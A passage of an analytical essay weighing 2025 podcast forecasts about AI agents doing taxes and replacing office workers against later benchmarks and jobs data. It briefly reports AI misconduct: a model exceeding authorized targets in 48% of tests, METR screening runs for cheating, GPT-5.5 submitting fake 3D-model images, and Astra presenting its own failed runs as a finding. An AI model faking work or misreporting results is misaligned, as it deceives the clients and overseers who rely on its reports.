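Patel also asked about having an agent do his taxes on its own, which combines many of these skills. The agent would have to go through his receipts, inbox and Amazon orders to work out which purchases were business expenses.

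Douglas did not think an agent could do Patel's taxes by May 2026 "with a high degree of trust". It could probably search Patel's email and click through the American tax-filing program TurboTax, but it might well miss something. Bricken was more confident, saying, "If you ask it to do your taxes, it'll do your taxes." He thought the difficulty was giving the agent a memory and access to every account, which people might not bother to do for a job that comes once a year.

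Douglas was sure of a narrower forecast. Asked whether an agent would reliably fill in receipts for company expense reports by the end of 2026, he said, "Absolutely." He also agreed that by then agents would point out what they were unsure of, such as whether an Airbnb stay had been for work, although doing so consistently would be "somewhat tricky".

Douglas would say only that a model could complete full tax returns by the same date "if someone cares about it", meaning that a laboratory would have to give it some RL on the tax code. He guessed that this would take one person a month. Patel had already objected that this was "not a real prediction". He also argued that if a model needs special training for taxes, it hasn't learned to generalize. Bricken thought a model could manage without such training. Douglas asked how many returns Patel himself would get wrong if he did everyone's in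 America, and Patel answered that he was asking only for the median return.

Douglas said later in the interview that there was no equivalent of SWE-bench for taxes. In July 2025, two months after the interview, the tax software company Column Tax published *TaxCalcBench*. Its researchers gave models all the information they needed for a set of simplified American tax returns, and the best model calculated fewer than a third of them correctly. The models misused tax tables and misjudged eligibility. This result only weakly supports Douglas's doubts about May 2026, because those models were ten months old by then.

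*TaxCalcBench* also tests the part of the job that RL is most likely to improve, because a tax calculation has a known right answer. Whether the champagne at a hotel was a business expense depends on facts that perhaps only Patel knows. The agent has to notice that it lacks those facts and ask for them, which the benchmark does not test.

The forecasts for the end of 2026 have a few weeks left, and no test measures exactly what they predict. The closest evidence on an agent's awareness of its limits comes from OpenAI, which gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their instructions. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That makes Astra easier to trust with someone's accounts, but an agent can stay within its instructions and still misclassify a receipt without asking.

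### Checking the work of many agents

Bricken expected, without giving a date, that people would stop asking whether an agent could do a task and start asking whether they could launch 100 agents, give them feedback and keep track of their work. He thought it "very plausible" that producing answers would become so easy that the limit would be a person's ability to check them. Ideally a program would score the results. Failing that, he suggested looking for agreement among the agents, since a finding that 20 of the 100 reached separately was more likely to be true.

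Agreement helps only if the agents make different mistakes. Copies of one model share the same training, so a hundred of them could agree because they are all wrong in the same way. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of METR's roughly two-hour tasks.

In April 2026, the programmer Willison described roughly the shift that Bricken expected. He said in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast* that he no longer typed about 95% of the code he produced, and that the bottleneck had moved to testing. He also described a policy at the software company StrongDM under which nobody writes or reads code. Such a company relies entirely on the automatic checks Bricken had hoped for, which leave openings for reward hacking.

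METR's testing of models is a more concrete example. Each test takes about 1,000 runs, which the agents could in theory finish in about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Part of the extra time is spent checking for cheating. Software and people flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and several reviewers then examine those runs before METR settles the scores. METR also has to set up the model and repair broken test software.

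Bricken had also named obstacles of that second kind. He said he often couldn't just launch Claude on a problem, because it might need an AI chip to work with, or careful permissions so that it couldn't take over a whole computing cluster. So delays can come before the agents start as well as after they finish. Neither Willison nor METR measured how much of the delay comes from checking, so Bricken's prediction has some support but hasn't been properly tested.

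## The argument that office jobs can be automated, the objections and the evidence

Near the end of the May 2025 interview, Douglas turned from coding and tax returns to office work as a whole. He told Patel that the world was "almost guaranteed to get" a "drop-in white collar worker" within five years (by May 2030), and he thought it "very likely in two" (by May 2027). The term refers to an AI system that can take over an office job much as a new remote employee would. Douglas didn't say which jobs it would have to cover or how well it would have to do them.

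### What the forecast was about

The forecast soon reached a wider public. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic researchers predict a ‘pretty terrible decade’ for humans*, an article for Fortune, quoted Douglas as predicting "a drop in white-collar workers". Removing the hyphen from "drop-in" and making "worker" plural turned a forecast about what AI systems will be able to do into one about how many people will have jobs. The article also applied the condition "even if current AI progress stalls" to the whole range of two to five years, but in the interview it applied only to the five-year forecast.

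A drop-in worker could exist without employment falling, because employers might be slow to use it or might hire more people to direct it. Employment could also fall without a drop-in worker, if better tools let four people do the work of five. Douglas did go on to imagine a world in which people had lost their jobs, so Fortune did not invent the theme, but he gave no figure for the losses.

That month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

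### The claim that existing methods are enough

Bricken then went further, saying that even if AI progress "totally stalls", people should expect white-collar tasks to be automated within five years, because the tasks are so valuable and the data on them is easy enough to collect. He said this would hold "even if you need to hand spoon every single task to the model". Douglas agreed, though he expected progress to continue. He said that today's algorithms were sufficient if they had enough of the right data, and that the cost of getting it was trivial compared with the salaries at stake.

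Douglas was describing a hypothetical in which laboratories stop inventing better algorithms but still gather data and train models on it. His claim therefore doesn't mean that the models of May 2025 could have done these jobs without further training.

The point about salaries applies much more strongly to large, standardized occupations than to small ones or to jobs that differ from one employer to the next. Suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people at $60,000 a year, and an agent takes over a tenth of their work at half the price. The agent would bring in $300 million a year, so a laboratory that spent $100 million on data and training would recover the money in four months, ignoring the cost of running the agent. In an occupation of 1,000 people, recovering the same outlay would take 33 years.

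When Patel asked what data they had in mind, Douglas described a range of possibilities. At the ambitious end, a laboratory would pre-train a model on "every screen in America" so that it learned to imitate people at work. RL would then train the model using a score that arrives only at the end of a long task but is easy to judge. If the task were building a website, the score might depend on whether the site works, stays online and pleases its users. The imitation is meant to supply the first successes that RL needs. Once a model can sometimes finish the whole website, nobody has to design a score for each small step.

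Patel worried that longer tasks would slow progress, since each attempt uses more computing before it receives a score. Bricken replied that people practise the hard parts of a task separately and that models could do the same. Douglas thought that laboratories could run enough attempts in parallel for many kinds of work, though not for slow experiments in biology. But running attempts in parallel increases their number without shortening them. If each attempt takes two hours and the model is adjusted only after its attempts finish, it can be adjusted only twelve times a day, even with a thousand copies running at once.

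Douglas later raised some doubt about how easy the data would be to collect. In February 2026, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic's Sholto Douglas on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), he distinguished between a company's documents and the expertise people used to create them, which nobody records. A screen recording captures more than a finished document does, but it shows what an accountant clicked, not why. Douglas expected models to absorb this expertise from their coworkers, as an intern does, in a "quite human-like way". This differs from feeding a model one task at a time, and it requires an ability that Patel thought models lacked.

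### Learning on the job

Patel explained his disagreement in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, about two weeks after the interview. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these jobs, which should have suited them well because they involve only short pieces of text. His human editors also started out imperfect, but they improved by noticing small things and working out what his audience liked. A model could pick up his preferences during a session but lost them when the session ended.

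Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone to students who each get one attempt and then have to leave, while the teacher writes down what went wrong for the next student to read. No set of notes would let a beginner play well on the first try. Patel also found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would undo a hard-won improvement after summarizing its session, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

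Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped immediately, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away. More data would not change this figure much, because a model that can do many parts of a job fairly well but can't build context can't work as an employee. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. His example was a video editor who, after six months, understands what the channel needs.

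Douglas and Bricken had answered some of this in advance. Douglas conceded that there was no evidence that models could learn from as few examples as people do. But he described systems that write notes on what a user wants and add them to later prompts. Whether such notes would be enough was, he thought, an open question; the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, might have to change for each user. He expected learning on the job to begin within a year or two. He stressed that the obstacle was interpreting feedback. When Claude wrote code that was 90% right, he often closed the suggestion and copied what he needed, and a system that counted this as a rejection would wrongly learn that the code hadn't helped him.

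Bricken thought that people underestimate how much teaching humans need. Someone who had never used Photoshop, for example, would want to watch a demonstration first. He expected larger models to need fewer examples. He compared a model with about 2 trillion parameters to the brain's estimated 30 to 300 trillion synapses, a gap of 15 to 150 times, though he admitted that he didn't know how to convert parameters into synapses. Douglas added that early language models were good only at what they were specially trained for, until broader training made GPT-4 good at many things. He expected RL to improve in the same way as laboratories applied it more widely, but the evidence is mixed on whether its gains spread beyond fields where answers can be checked.

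These replies support the forecast of a drop-in worker better than they support the claim about stalled progress, because a new form of memory, or a model that learns from far fewer examples, would itself be progress. If progress stops, the laboratories have only hand-feeding, and Patel's objection then weakens the economic argument too. Teaching a model a skill that every accountant shares can repay a large investment, but teaching it one podcaster's taste in clips is worthwhile only if the model can learn it cheaply on the job.

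Readers of the essay disagreed about how much learning on the job matters. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt shared Patel's doubt that existing systems could automate most office work. But he argued that people also learn by noticing what went well and adjusting, much as models do in RL, and that models are just worse at judging their own work and need more examples. He thought most useful tasks were beyond AI for other reasons, such as models' poor performance as agents. A writer of the scenario *AI 2027* expected flexible learning on the job by the end of 2028, because AI systems that write code would speed up the research it required.

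Patel (2025) returned to the subject in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, published on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He noted that a supply chain of companies was building practice environments to teach models to use web browsers and Excel. He argued that this work was pointless if models would soon learn on the job, and that AGI was not close if they wouldn't. He expected laboratories to release something they would call continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

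The dilemma is a good argument that AGI is not imminent, but it does not refute Bricken's claim, because he had supposed that models might lack general intelligence and that companies would train them for one job after another anyway. His claim depends on how much of a typical job consists of skills common to many employers.

### Missing abilities and the supply of computing power

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu thought that the missing abilities would take much longer. They had run the research group Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Patel has invested in it. They didn't expect AGI until 2045 or later, according to the description of their Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), released a month before the one with Douglas and Bricken. They also expected explosive economic growth, so they disagreed with Douglas mainly about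 how soon it would come.

Patel put two of their arguments to his guests. One was that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, had also once looked like the beginnings of a general intelligence, because it could explore and played at a very high level. It turned out to need far more than small additions, and language models might too. Douglas replied that AlphaZero could not start learning from the real world because it had no general understanding of language or concepts. Language models have that understanding, he said, so they succeed at some real tasks and can improve from there. His reply explains why language models are a better starting point, but not how many other abilities they still need.

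The other argument was about computing power. Erdil and Besiroglu thought models were still far from handling long contexts, acting coherently over time and working well with images and other media. Past advances, such as the one in reasoning, had needed many orders of magnitude more compute. In his essay, Patel puts the growth of training compute at more than fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold in five years. That rate can't continue beyond about 2030 because of limits on chips, electricity and the size of the economy. These limits are the basis for the slower path Patel raised when discussing computer use.

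Douglas accepted the reasoning and said he had helped inspire a section on it, "this decade or bust", in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. But he expected the abilities to arrive in time. The slowdown hasn't begun. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

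There may be too few chips to run AI workers even if training them succeeds. Patel quoted estimates that the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, and would have 100 million by 2028. If one H100 matches a human brain, as some estimates have it, that would be enough for 100 million AI workers. Douglas instead compared speeds. An H100 might run a mid-sized model at 1,000 tokens a second, while by one estimate people think at about 10, so one chip could do the thinking of 100 people, and 100 million chips could do the thinking of 10 billion. Both calculations assume that nobody needs the chips for anything else.

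Douglas settled on perhaps "tens of millions of geniuses in a data center". He thought it "highly likely we get dramatically inference bottlenecked in 2027 and 2028", meaning there would be too few chips to meet demand for running models. Manufacturers would respond, but with a delay. The shortage would begin just as his two-year forecast ended, so a drop-in worker could exist in May 2027 and still cost too much for most of the jobs it could do. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues already observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that many tasks don't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading model.

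### The "pretty terrible decade"

Douglas feared that office work would be automated well before physical work. In that case, people would lose their jobs before AI had produced new medicines, and without robots nobody could build much more than before. He called this "a pretty terrible decade" and expected robotics to bring great abundance afterwards. Bricken described an extreme version in which people wear earphones and smart glasses while an AI tells them which objects to pick up.

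This reflects Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines find some intellectual work easier than movements people make without thinking, such as opening a door. Douglas considered the paradox "a little bit fake". He thought robots lagged because programmers had published a vast amount of code, while nobody had recorded human movement on a similar scale.

The gap may be narrowing sooner than he feared. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) measures the share of tasks on five robotics benchmarks that the best system completes in at least four out of five attempts. That share was 43% in November 2026, up from 25% in August and 17% a year before that. General language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of systems designed for robots. But most tasks with real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are slow.

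Patel was less gloomy about the decade. He suggested that wages might rise, since a huge supply of AI labour would create demand for people to do the physical work that complements it. That would depend on how many displaced office workers competed for those jobs.

Douglas advised governments to plan for automated office work by securing computing power that companies in their country could use, along with the energy to run it. He said they should also invest in AI companies and robotics, and keep people free to choose which AI runs on their devices. He particularly wanted to prevent a "capital lock-in", in which those who owned shares or land before AGI stay far richer than everyone else. He also called for work on AI safety and for automated biology research, so that the benefits arrive sooner. He wanted governments to break their economies into measurable tasks and track how many of them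 AI can do. He said the proceeds would have to be shared broadly, but admitted he didn't have all the answers on how to do it.

Amodei gave Axios a more specific proposal for sharing the gains, a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn each time someone uses a model. Patel put more weight on the survival of courts, contracts and tax systems, without which nobody could collect such a tax. He warned that heavy regulation might drive AI firms abroad or into the black market.

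### Tests of office work

By February 2026 Douglas was describing Claude as close to a coworker in office tasks. It could use PowerPoint and was "quite capable" at Excel, though "not perfect there yet", TBPN Digest reports. He also acknowledged that tests based on long tasks have a weakness, because most office workers never spend six hours on one thing but switch constantly between several.

One of the harder tests is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built from 240 real, complete freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026),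 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the projects because US export controls interrupted the test. It would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the others. It also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. A second agent played a demanding client, inspecting the work and sending it back for correction.

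The index leans towards design and media, so a low score doesn't rule out the automation of more routine office jobs. The difficulty of grading its projects is a more general problem for Douglas's training plan. When the organizers tried using AI reviewers instead of people, the AI reviewers overstated GPT-5.5's pass rate almost threefold. In one project GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a reviewer could tell they were fake only by opening the model itself. A long project may therefore be hard for a machine to score even if its outcome is clear to the client.

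Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The highest scorers in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that every one of these pieces of work would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

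*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a further round of tests in November. Again, no model met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. One simple charting task had already been dropped from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. For now, this looks more like the automation of single tasks than the arrival of a drop-in worker.

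A job differs from a task partly because the worker has to find the relevant material. In *WorkWorlds* (2026), agents met 76.7% of the criteria when they received files an expert had prepared for the task, but 68.0% when they could see everything the employee could see. These agents did worse when they had more to search through, whereas Bricken had suggested that models often fail because people give them too little context.

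ORGWorld comes closest to testing Douglas's point about switching between duties. It puts agents through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they must follow company rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. If each day were independent, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a workweek about 16% of the time. An employer might tolerate some failures, as with a new employee, but would need to know how serious they were.

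OpenAI's GDPval covers a wider range of occupations. Kan and colleagues criticize it for choosing fields by their share of the economy, since they see AI's effects as concentrated in a few valuable fields. Their alternative, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This selection makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but a forecast about white-collar work in general also needs to cover ordinary occupations.

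None of these results can test the claim about stalled progress, because progress didn't stall. The gains on the Remote Labor Index came from new models, better software around them and larger budgets all at once. A fair test would be to take a model from May 2025, train it on data from one occupation after another with the methods of that time, and see how many jobs it could do.

### Employment so far

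The evidence on jobs is mixed, and clearest for young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement. In October, the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen.

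Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in occupations with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

The Stanford and French findings lend some support to Amodei's warning about entry-level work, though they are far from showing the loss of half of such jobs, and the period he gave runs until 2030. They are weaker evidence about Douglas's forecast, since a company whose senior staff do more with AI can stop hiring juniors long before any system could take over a junior's whole job.
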